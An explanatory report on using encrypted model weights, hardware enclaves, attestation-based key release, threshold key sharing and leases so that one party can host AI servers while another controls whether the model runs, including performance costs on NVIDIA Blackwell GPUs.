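# Encrypted weights and confidential computing: can one party hold the servers while another controls the model?

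## What does it mean to hold the servers but not the use of the model?

Confidential computing processes data inside an isolated part of a processor, so that the people who run the machine cannot read the data. Most mobile phones have such a part, which protects the face template used to unlock the phone, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Server processors gained this feature more recently, and the chips that run AI models more recently still.

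AI developers care about separating control of the servers from control of the model because a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who can read the file and has the hardware to run it has the model. A company that wants its model to run abroad, or on a customer's premises, would normally have to hand over the file and lose practical control of it. Encrypting the file and withholding the key can let one party house the machines while another decides whether the model runs on them. The custodian is the party that physically holds and powers the servers. The model owner is the party that trained the model or holds the rights to it, and the key holder is whoever must consent before anyone can decrypt the file.

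### The weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters, which let it process inputs and generate outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Developers set the weights during training, adjusting them a little at a time as the model processes an enormous amount of text. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained its *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* model on 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the safety report, while copying one costs almost nothing.

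Suppose a company in country A places a model with one trillion parameters on servers owned by an operator in country B. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer disk drive. Over a line that carries ten gigabits per second, a copy could leave the building in about thirteen minutes. Models of this size already exist. Xiaomi's has 1.02 trillion parameters, mostly in a one-byte format, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has released one with 2.8 trillion, as Leung (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Anyone may download those two, but the company in A wants to keep its model to itself and still run it in B, perhaps because its customers there need quick responses or because the law requires them to keep their data in the country.

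To answer a question, a processor turns the text into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table of weights after another. In a simplified step, it might multiply the inputs 2 and 3 by the weights 0.5 and 4 and add the results, giving 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 4 = 13, which becomes an input to the next step. If the processor had a scrambled version of the second weight, say 71 instead of 4, it would get 214, and every later step would build on the error. Xiaomi's model uses 42 billion weights for each token, and the processor needs the true value of every weight and every input.

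*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes that inference, or running a trained model to get answers, requires full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Some mathematical schemes could in principle avoid this by computing directly on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed that AI services need.

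### Keys, signatures and hashes

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a particular piece of information, can unscramble it. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide by the American digital-rights group EFF, gives the example of Caesar's cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that A becomes D. The cipher is the rule "shift the letters" and the key is the number three. Modern ciphers such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, use far more complicated rules, which are public, so their security depends on keeping the key secret. *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, compares a key to the combination of a safe, because the strength of the safe no longer matters once an adversary knows the combination.

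Caesar's method and AES are both symmetric, so the same key encrypts and decrypts. Symmetric encryption is fast even on large files, so it suits a terabyte of weights, but the sender must somehow get the secret key to a distant recipient. Asymmetric encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The owner can give the public key to anybody, and anyone who has it can encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Asymmetric encryption is slow and best for short messages.

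Engineers therefore combine the two. They encrypt the large file with a symmetric key, then encrypt that short key with another key to produce a wrapped key. (NIST's *Key wrapping* defines the term more narrowly, requiring a symmetric outer key and protection of the inner key against tampering as well as reading. In looser usage the outer key may be of either type.) The company in A can send the encrypted terabyte to B once and store it on any disk there, with the wrapped key beside it. Only the outer key has to stay in A, and an AES key is at most 32 bytes long.

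An operator can still keep the encrypted file and wait, hoping that the key will leak or that somebody will break the cipher. Security engineers call this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later".

The holder of a private key can also use it to compute a digital signature for any message, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If somebody alters the message, the check fails. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes, without a key, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a quite different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file that matches. The SHA-384 procedure would reduce the whole terabyte to 48 bytes. The company in A can use hashes to recognise exactly which program a machine in B has loaded, provided it can trust the machine's report, which signatures make possible.

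A signature proves little unless the person checking it knows whose public key it is. Web browsers deal with this through certificates, in which a trusted authority states that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers come with a list of these authorities installed. EFF warns that a certificate identifies a key's holder but doesn't show whether the holder is honest, and that a thief who copies a private key can pass for its owner. Both warnings apply to confidential computing, where the chip maker takes the place of the certificate authority.

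### The gap while the model runs

Suppose the operator in B receives the file over an encrypted line and stores it in encrypted form. Security engineers would call the data safe in transit and at rest. To run the model, though, the operator's server has to decrypt the file, so it needs the key, and both the key and the weights are then in memory that the operator administers. NVIDIA explains in *Confidential Computing for AI* that systems must eventually decrypt data and models in memory to process them.

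A data-centre administrator already has enough access to get at a model's weights and keys. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists ordinary ways to do it, including reading the memory of a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared physical one), taking unencrypted weights off a disk, and attaching a standard debugging tool.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that only hardware isolation can close this gap. Several of them work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security services to AI developers, and the paper declares that interest. Their conclusion leaves out computation on encrypted numbers, which may yet become practical. The gap itself does not depend on their judgement, because it follows from the arithmetic of running a model.

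Hardware isolation, even when done very well, also leaves the weights unencrypted somewhere. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on the theft of models from the memory of AI chips, describes how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips handle weights in confidential mode. The chips encrypt traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, but the weights sit unencrypted in the fast memory next to the AI chip's circuits, because every step of the computation needs them immediately and encryption would slow each access too much. The hardware protects them there by restricting which programs can read that memory. How well this protection holds up against someone who owns the servers is a separate question.

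### The parties and what they fear

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties in any such arrangement: the model owner, the user who sends in data, and the service provider, who is the custodian. Two other parties also matter for control.

One is the key holder. This is often the model owner, as with the company in A, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for the most dangerous models even the owner might lock itself out of the readable weights from the start of training. It is also easy to misidentify the key holder. Cloud companies rent out key-management services, which store keys and apply the customer's rules about who may use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever hosts such a service can technically decrypt the weights once it gets the encrypted file. If the company in A kept its key in a service that the operator in B ran, the operator would in effect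 be a key holder.

The company in A also has to trust the chip maker. It cannot inspect a processor in B, so it relies on secrets that the manufacturer built in and on the manufacturer's assurance that the isolation works. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the big cloud companies' confidential products as essentially collaborations between hardware vendors and cloud operators, and a customer has to trust both.

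The company in A fears copying most. An operator with the readable file could sell the model, pass it to its government, or train it a little further to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. According to the safety report, removing safeguards is much easier with open weights than with a model behind an online service. None of these acts is reversible, because nobody can recall a copy. The safety report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is some reassurance about outside thieves, but less about a custodian, who has no need to break in.

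The operator in B also faces risks. Its machines must run a program it may not fully understand, and NVIDIA notes that infrastructure providers cannot be sure a customer's software is free of malicious code. If businesses in B come to rely on the model, the key holder could cut them off by refusing to release or renew the key. The decision might come from the company in A or from its government, and the operator would have to explain it to customers.

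Users in B may distrust both the operator and the model's controller, since either could want to read what they type. This gives the operator a reason to welcome the lock, because it can then offer banks and ministries a service in which it cannot see their data.

The same suspicions apply to the program that loads the key and runs the model. It could secretly send users' questions back to the company in A if that company writes and compiles it alone, or leak the weights if the operator does. The best remedy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose requires nothing beyond the hash. The source code is opened to all parties, who each compile it separately by an exactly repeatable process and compare the results.

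### Four powers over a running model

Control over a model is easier to reason about as four separate powers. Using a model means getting answers from it, which doesn't require having the model file or the machine. Copying it means making a second working file. Changing it means altering the weights, or the software and standing instructions around them, so that the model behaves differently. Stopping it means ending the service on a given set of servers. The table covers the copy in country B, for which the company in country A holds the key. The company also keeps the original in A. An ideal lock here means hardware that never leaks and a key that reaches only the program the key holder has approved.

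| Power | Unprotected weights on the operator's servers | Behind an ideal lock |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The operator, and anyone it admits | Only with the consent of both: the company releases the key, the operator runs the machine |
| Copy | The operator | The company; the operator can duplicate only the scrambled file |
| Change | The operator | The company, by choosing which program receives the key |
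| Stop | The operator | Either party alone |

Without encrypted weights and confidential computing, the operator can copy, change, use and stop the model, and the company in A has only a contract to rely on. With these protections, the operator can no longer copy or change the model, and using it requires both parties to agree. The operator can still stop the model, and the company now can too, by refusing to release the key. If a machine in B already has the key, though, the refusal takes effect only when the machine next has to request it.

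No technical lock can prevent the server operator from stopping the model. NVIDIA, which sells confidential computing and has no reason to exaggerate its limits, acknowledges that the platform operator "can still power the box off, block the network, or refuse to launch" the protected machine, and that the technology is no defence against denial of service. The operator can also use its control of the network more selectively, for instance to block some of the model's users while serving the rest, as long as it can tell their traffic apart.

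If the model were shut off in B, the company would lose its customers there and whatever it had paid for the servers, but it would still have the model. The operator would have a terabyte of encrypted weights it could not read and a hall of working machines, on which it could load a model that anyone may download.

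## How can a machine run a model that the machine's owner cannot read?

The operator in country B has the machines and the encrypted terabyte of model weights, and the company in country A has the key. The model can run only if the key reaches B, and the company wants to send it there without the operator obtaining it. With confidential computing, the key goes to an isolated part of the processor, called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. The company releases the key only after receiving an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies to a remote party which chip and which software are running.

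Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for such a system in June 2025. NVIDIA has a more detailed design for developers who want to place their newest models in customers' own buildings, and it follows much the same sequence.

### From power-on to the key request

The company in A does most of the preparation. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider encrypts the weights, writes the rules for releasing the key, and builds and signs the guest image, which contains all the software that will run inside the enclave. The operator in B configures the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), the host operating system and the confidential mode of the AI chips, then launches the image.

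On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, can read all of their memory. Newer server processors can prevent this with a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to corrupt the contents, rearrange them or restore an older copy. An administrator in B who dumps the memory to a file gets encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the hardware must provide this protection, because an administrator could disable or bypass protection that exists only in software.

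While the image loads, the hardware computes hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program. These hashes are called the measurement, and they identify the software in the enclave. If the operator added a line to the program that copies the weights to a disk, the machine would still start, because the measurement doesn't restrict what an owner can run on its own server. But the measurement would no longer match the one on the company's list, so the altered program would not get the key.

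Most of the arithmetic happens on GPUs, the chips that multiply the inputs by the weights. A GPU is separate from the main processor and has its own memory, so the protection has to cover both. An NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode starts in a locked state, sets up an encrypted session with the processor's enclave, restricts its debugging and measuring tools, and signs its own attestation. For chips without such a mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the server reserves an ordinary GPU for the enclave. They do not consider this fully secure, because the data crosses from processor to GPU unencrypted.

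### How the key crosses the border

The program in the enclave now needs the key. It has no network connection of its own, only a narrow channel to the operator's software, so every message between the enclave and the company's key service passes through that software.

The key service in A first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The program in the enclave generates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside the enclave. The processor then signs a statement containing the nonce, the measurement and the new public key, and the GPU signs its own report.

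Before it answers, the key service follows the certificates back to the chip makers to confirm that the signatures come from genuine hardware. It also checks that the makers have not revoked any of those certificates, that the measurement is on the approved list, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. If every check passes, the enclave passes it the wrapped key, the short encrypted key that was sent to B with the weights. The service unwraps this key, encrypts it again with the enclave's new public key, and sends it back. Only the enclave can open the reply, because only it has the matching private key.

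Each check blocks a particular attack. The operator could record a valid attestation and resend it later from an unprotected machine, but the nonce would no longer match. It could also run a genuine enclave and pass off its live attestation as coming from another computer, but the reply would be encrypted to the enclave's key, so the other computer couldn't decrypt it.

An old version of the program is harder to deal with. If the company approved version 1 and researchers later found a hole in it, the operator could launch version 1 again, get a genuine attestation, and break in through the hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, and the only remedy they give is for the key holder to promptly remove old measurements from the approved list. They also warn about enclaves that can start in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program run.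 If a key service accepts an enclave in debug mode, it effectively hands over the weights.

The company does not have to do all the checking itself. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, a customer can check the GPU's evidence through NVIDIA's cloud service, on the machine itself, or through a service the customer runs. NVIDIA recommends its cloud service for most production use. If the company in A used that service, it would depend on NVIDIA's servers being up as well as on its chips being sound.

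### Weights, links and the first question

Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights inside the processor's enclave, encrypts them again for the GPU, and sends them through a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that holds only encrypted data. The GPU then decrypts the weights into its own memory.

The terabyte of weights in this example does not fit on one GPU. An NVIDIA B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the model needs at least six of them, and in practice a server with eight. The GPUs continually exchange intermediate results, and anyone who could read that traffic would learn a good deal about what users typed and what the model answered. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their design. The first general release of confidential mode for the B200 allowed only one GPU per protected virtual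 machine, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Eight can now work together over encrypted links, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured performance on such a server.

In the container version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the service accepts its first user request only after the key has arrived and the program has read the weights. A bank in B can then send its question in one of two ways. If the encrypted connection ends at the operator's server, outside the enclave, the weights stay secret but the operator can read the question before passing it on. Alternatively, the bank's software can request and check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt the question to a key that exists only inside the enclave. Neither the operator nor the company in A can then read the question.

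### Who can change the rules

Anyone who can edit the rules for releasing the key can decrypt the model without breaking the enclave, by adding one line that lets an ordinary computer request decryption. The right to edit those rules, or to decide who may edit them, therefore gives someone as much power as holding the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service.

The most convenient option is the hosting cloud company's key-management service, in an account that belongs to the model owner. Such services often support attestation already. But the model owner's administrators, or anyone who steals one of their logins, can change the rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a theft on Amazon's cloud. An intruder with an administrator's account finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that locks them, edits the policy and decrypts the weights. The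 cloud company could also bypass the rules, so this arrangement offers little protection against an operator in B that is itself the cloud company.

The company could instead run the key service on its own machine in A. Only the company could then change the rules, and it could refuse the key at any time. A dishonest or hacked employee with the right to edit the rules would remain a danger, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge in their list of risks. The company would have to build the service well, connect it securely over the internet and check attestations correctly. The two firms expect the building and the checking to be hard engineering. If the line between A and B fails, a server in B that restarts cannot get its key, which can disrupt service for users.

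The third place to keep the key is inside the enclave, which generates the key and never releases it. If the rules are part of the program, nobody, including the company, can edit them without changing the measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, as in effect requiring this for models that need the report's two highest levels of security. This design is awkward to build because some kinds of enclave cannot store a secret across a restart. One workaround is to keep the enclave running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would then erase the key.

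Keeping the key in the enclave protects best against copying, but once the key is in B, the company can't stop the model by withholding the key unless the program needs periodic permission from A. The company's own server in A is a better place for the key if the owner cares most about being able to withhold it. The owner could also keep the key service offline except when a machine needs the key, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models. Other options are to divide the key among several parties or lend it for a limited time.

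In NVIDIA's version for virtual machines, the model provider puts its keys and rules in an on-premises key service. If that service is on the operator's premises, the operator can get around the rules in the same way the cloud company can.

### Who has to read the program

An approved measurement shows that a particular program is running, but not that the program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a program with an export function. If the owner approves that program, the attestation will be valid and the function will still work.

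The company in A therefore has to check the code for any way the weights could leak, and the operator and its customers have to check it for any way the questions could leak. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the model owner and the operator either share the source code between them or publish it. If they only share it, users have to trust the other two. Publishing it reveals little about the owner's model, because the program only fetches the weights, decrypts them and runs them, and a well-made one works for many different models. The program must not contain any of the owner's secrets in any case, because its image isn't encrypted and anyone with a copy could take it apart.

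Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported in September that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, plans to open the full serving software for its confidential service so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak customers' data. These audits are for customers' benefit and don't address the protection of Cohere's weights.

NVIDIA says the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's source code, and that only high-assurance deployments may need a source review or a third-party audit. That may be enough for two companies with a contract and a shared court. It is weak assurance for a company and an operator in different countries, each of which may suspect that the other's government has influenced the code. NVIDIA also says its design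 doesn't protect against a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider.

Reading the source code shows what a program does only if the program was compiled from that code. Even if the party that compiles it is honest, a hacker on its machine could insert something. To detect this, the parties can each compile the code separately and compare results, which engineers call a reproducible build. An auditor in B reads the code, compiles it and hashes the result. If the hash equals the measurement in the attestation, the auditor knows that the code in the enclave is the code it read, no matter who compiled the copy that runs.

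Building an enclave usually means compiling the program, packing it into a container image (a bundle with everything the program needs) and packaging that for the enclave. To get identical results, each of these steps must give the same output every time. If the compiler stamps the time of day into its output, for example, the results won't match. Where exact repetition isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools that compare the compiled program with the source, though using them takes more judgement.

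A reproducible build also can't detect a flaw that everyone shares. If all the parties use the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same corrupted program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showing that a build process for Intel enclaves fetched its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The two companies advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

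### Who relies on whom

NVIDIA divides the people involved in such a system into seven roles. The table lists these roles and includes the parties from the running example where they fit.

| Party | Controls | Others rely on it for | Must not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the company in A) | Weights, guest image, key-release policy | Defining the approved program | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
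| Enterprise data owner (a bank in B) | Approved users, data handling, retention | Deciding what data may go in and what the service may log | Readable weights, keys, model internals |
| Platform operator (the operator in B) | Servers, firmware updates, launch, network, storage | Keeping the service up and launching it correctly | Readable weights, keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools, GPU set-up | A correct implementation and prompt fixes | Production keys, unless it openly runs the key service |
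| Application developer | Gateway, handling of prompts, user permissions | Application behaviour and logging | Keys and readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, release rules, key service | Enforcing the rules and keeping an audit record | Administration of the servers, by default |
| End user | Questions, files, images | Sending only permitted inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

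Most of the trust once placed in the operator moves to the key-release authority. The operator still has to keep the servers running, but the design assumes it will try to read the model. The authority holds the list of approved measurements and the rules for releasing keys, and NVIDIA concedes that the design fails if someone compromises one of the authority's administrators.

The roles protect anyone only if different parties fill them. In a small deployment the operator might well be the bank's own computing department, which is harmless to the company in A. But if the operator also becomes the key-release authority, the third column of its row no longer describes the risk, because a party that must never see the weights now decides who can see them. If the company in A, as model provider, writes both the application and the guest image, the bank is relying on that company not to record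 its questions, and NVIDIA says its design doesn't stop an application from logging them.

### Putting the rules in a file

The parties still need to record what they have agreed. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification for a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. The file identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must provide. The model's builder and a second party, the "custodian", both sign it.

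The word "custodian" is confusing here. In OPAQUE's scheme, the custodian runs the key-release service, so it is a key holder whether or not it also owns the servers. If the operator in B were the custodian, the manifest would record the agreement, but the operator could still access the key.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an exchange much like the one above. The protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor then produces an attestation that binds the challenge to the program's measurement and a fresh transport key, and the GPU does the same if the policy requires it. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, then seals the decryption key to that one launch. The broker must know in advance which manifest to accept, because otherwise an operator could present a manifest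 it had written and properly signed itself. The specification also requires a program that fails to renew its permission on time to stop serving and wipe its key.

The manifest contributes a common format that both sides can sign and inspect, which could spare each pair of companies from inventing its own. Designs from NVIDIA and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic also keep weights from the host, so Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, overstated the novelty when he told Pogorelec that confidential AI has so far protected the customer from the model and that "WCM protects the model from the customer."

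The only evidence that it works on real machines comes from OPAQUE. The company says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files.

The public can run only a much weaker version. Siddique demonstrated it for the Agentic AI Foundation by sending the broker two requests, one with an approved measurement and one with a measurement that stood for a modified program. The broker released the key for the first request and refused the second because its measurement wasn't on the list. But the key was a placeholder, the attestations were synthetic, and no weights or enclave were involved. The public test suite has 91 checks, at four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and the reference software passes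 them all.

Those passes show that the software makes the right decision when it receives a given piece of evidence. The suite doesn't test whether real hardware would produce trustworthy evidence, because it uses made-up certificates for the processors and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique describes the run as a self-test, not an independent certification. He also notes that a change of state in a Python program can't prove that a production machine has erased a key from its memory, and the renewal rule depends on that erasure. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can also produce valid signatures.

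### What it costs in speed

An operator will not accept these protections if they halve the number of customers each server can handle. Asad and Grunseid measured the performance loss on one machine with an Intel Xeon processor and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, changing only whether the GPU's confidential mode and Intel's protected virtual machine were both on or both off. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential AI services and would benefit from a low figure, but their paper reports the bad results in as much detail as the good ones.

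| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard serving software, 64 simultaneous requests | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, patched software | About 1% in a typical test, 6.5% in the worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, patched, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, same test | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, patched, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
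| Training a model of 41 billion parameters on eight GPUs | 13% |

A service that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would need about 1,030 if protection reduced throughput by 3 per cent, and about 1,640 if it reduced throughput by 39 per cent. Most of the difference comes from software.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the main processor sends the GPU a series of commands. In confidential mode these commands travel over an encrypted channel, which raises the time for each from about 3.5 microseconds to 15.7. In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step. At roughly 12 extra microseconds each, they should add 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51. Recording a whole step once and replaying it with a single command can reduce this delay. In a stripped-down test, this cut the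 time per step from 2.41 times the unprotected figure to 1.04 times.

The 39 per cent loss has another cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU computes the next one, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which almost eliminated the wait. Their table overstates the improvement because it compares a small model before the fix with a much larger one after it, and a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. But they also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection, so the fix appears to work. At the time of their tests, the standard serving programs did not yet include it.

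Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove. Encryption takes 10 to 18 per cent of the bandwidth of those links, and small messages take about four times as long. The effect on users depends on the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data, which is greatest while they process the question and small while they generate the answer. MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, therefore lost about 3 per cent of its throughput on long answers (2,048 tokens) and 14 per cent on short ones (256 tokens). Many chat replies are closer to the shorter length, so an operator with ordinary chat customers should probably expect to lose more than 3 per cent. Spreading the model over fewer GPUs helps. Four GPUs encrypted less traffic than eight and still delivered 94 per cent of the throughput.

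The command channel was already the bottleneck on the older H100. Asad and Grunseid cite an independent study of that chip that found the same structure and attributed it to the control path, not the encryption of bulk data. Faster encryption circuits alone would not have removed the bottleneck.

Confidential mode slows the loading of weights, from 51.6 gigabytes a second per GPU to 3.5 in one test. At those speeds, the terabyte in the example, split over eight GPUs that load at the same time, would take about 36 seconds instead of two or three. The delay occurs only when a server starts, because the weights then stay in the GPUs' memory. Asad and Grunseid didn't time the attestation or the launch of the protected machine.

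Asad and Grunseid also used only one server. A model with one trillion parameters fits on one, but a model with 2.8 trillion, such as Moonshot's, would need at least two at a byte per parameter. Confidential mode on this hardware blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data for another server has to go through the main processor and the same slow encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid expect a coming standard for attaching devices to enclaves to remove this detour once chips and drivers support it.

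## Can the key be divided so that no single party can switch the model on?

In the setup described so far, the company in country A alone holds the key to the copy of its model in country B. The operator has to trust the company not to cut it off, and everybody has to trust the company's staff not to misuse the key. Key escrow and threshold sharing spread that trust over more parties. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the key and hands it over under stated conditions. In threshold sharing, n parties each keep a piece of the key, called a share, and any t of them can use the key together.

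Key escrow and threshold sharing have opposite effects on control. Suppose the company leaves a copy of its key with a notary in a third country, who must release it to an approved enclave in B if the company goes bankrupt. This gives the operator some protection against losing access to the model. But the company and the notary can now each switch the model on without the other's consent, and a thief could steal the key from either of them. Threshold sharing instead divides the key among several parties, who can keep the model off if enough of them refuse to cooperate.

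### How a key splits into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. Every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks with a curve that encodes the secret, so each participant needs only one number, no longer than the secret.

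The simplest case uses a straight line, which takes two points to determine. Say the key is the number 42, and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The dealer, who divides the key, picks a random slope, here 15, and uses the line f(x) = 42 + 15x, whose height at x = 0 is the key. The dealer works modulo 97, which means subtracting 97 whenever a result reaches 97 or more. The three parties get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. A fourth party would get 5, because 42 + 60 = 102 and 102 − 97 = 5.

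Parties 1 and 2 see the line rise by 15 in one step, so they go one step back from 57 and reach 42. Parties 2 and 3 find the same slope and go two steps back from 72 to reach 42. Parties 1 and 3 see a rise of 30 over two steps, or 15 per step, and also reach 42.

On its own, party 1 knows only that the line passes through 57 at x = 1. A secret of 10 would require a slope of 47, and a secret of 90 would require a slope of 64, because 90 + 64 = 154, which wraps round to 57. Each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 97 are equally likely and party 1 learns nothing about the key from its share. Without the wrapping, party 1 could rule out every secret above 57 if it knew that the slope wasn't negative.

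For a real 256-bit AES key, the dealer replaces 97 with a prime larger than the key. To require three shares, the dealer uses a parabola with two random coefficients. In general, requiring t shares takes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 60, the shares become 5, 65 and 28. A thief who stole party 1's share last year (57) and party 2's share this year (65) would calculate a secret of 49 instead of 42. The new shares protect the key only if the parties destroy their old ones, since any two who kept theirs can still recover 42. Shamir noted that when an executive leaves a company, their share is deleted only if even they can no longer access it. A government that leaves a treaty can promise to delete its share, but the others can't check that it did.

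### Who can start it and who can stop it

If the key is split among n parties with a threshold of t, it takes t of them to switch the model on. Blocking it takes at least n − t + 1 parties, because if fewer refuse, the remaining t or more can still go ahead. For a given n, raising t makes unauthorised use harder but also makes obstruction easier.

| Rule | Parties needed to switch on | Refusals needed to block | Lost shares the group survives | Stolen shares that reveal nothing |
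|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (five full copies) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Under 3-of-5, any three shareholders can start the model if the other two are unavailable, hostile or hacked, but they can also start it over the other two's objections. Under 5-of-5, nobody can start it without everyone's agreement, so any one shareholder can demand concessions in return for its consent. Losing a single share would also make the encrypted weights useless unless someone had kept a spare copy of the key. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group of mutually suspicious people. He preferred to choose the threshold t and the number of shares n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block.

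### After the shareholders say yes

The shares have to be combined somewhere. If three shareholders send theirs to an office in A, whoever runs that office has the whole key and can use it again without anyone's consent. It is better for each shareholder to check the enclave's attestation itself and encrypt its share so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave then assembles the key, uses it and erases it. Shamir described a similar device for signing company cheques. It reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and destroys the copy afterwards.

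However, the mathematics does not force the shareholders to use the enclave. Any three of the five, the number needed to switch the model on, could instead combine their shares on an ordinary laptop. If the operator in B gave them the encrypted file, they would have a permanent, readable copy. The group can make this harder by keeping the key inside an enclave of its own and dividing only the right to approve its release. Three dishonest members could still approve a program that exports the weights, but they would have to do it through a service that records the approval.

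Consent is also hard to withdraw, because a shareholder's refusal has no effect until a machine next requests the key. A server that runs without interruption may not request it again for months.

The owner could send an order to stop, but in B the order would have to pass through the operator's software, which could discard it. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system of this kind for adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. The adapter's owner sends the enclave a signed revocation request, and the enclave checks the signature, runs a cleanup routine and returns a final attestation with a revocation marker. If the operator in B discarded such a request, the owner would notice that no confirmation had come back but could do nothing about it.

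### Leases

A lease avoids this problem by requiring the program to shut down and erase the key at a set time unless the key holder has renewed its permission. An operator that blocks the renewal messages only stops its own service. It can't forge a renewal, because the key holder signs each one, and it can't reuse an old one if each must respond to a fresh nonce. The remaining weak point is the clock the program uses to tell when its permission expires.

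Computers on a network normally get the time from the operating system. *T-Lease* (2021), a design for leases inside enclaves, assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, so an enclave can't trust it for the time. The attacker might change the clock's value or speed, delay messages or slow the processor. If the operator made the enclave's clock run at a tenth of its true speed, a one-day lease would last ten days. That leaves only time sources built into the hardware, such as the processor's own counters or a separate security chip, and even these can be unreliable. Intel's SGX, an older kind of enclave that protects a single program, offered a trusted-time function, but a compromised operating system could delay its answers, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks. Asking a time server over the network is no better, since the host also controls the network card.

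*TriHaRd* (2025) is a time service for enclaves that spreads the clock over several machines. It assumes an attacker controls at most f of 2f + 1 machines, so a cluster of five can tolerate two malicious ones. The operator in B owns all five, so the method would help against it only if most of the machines were in somebody else's building.

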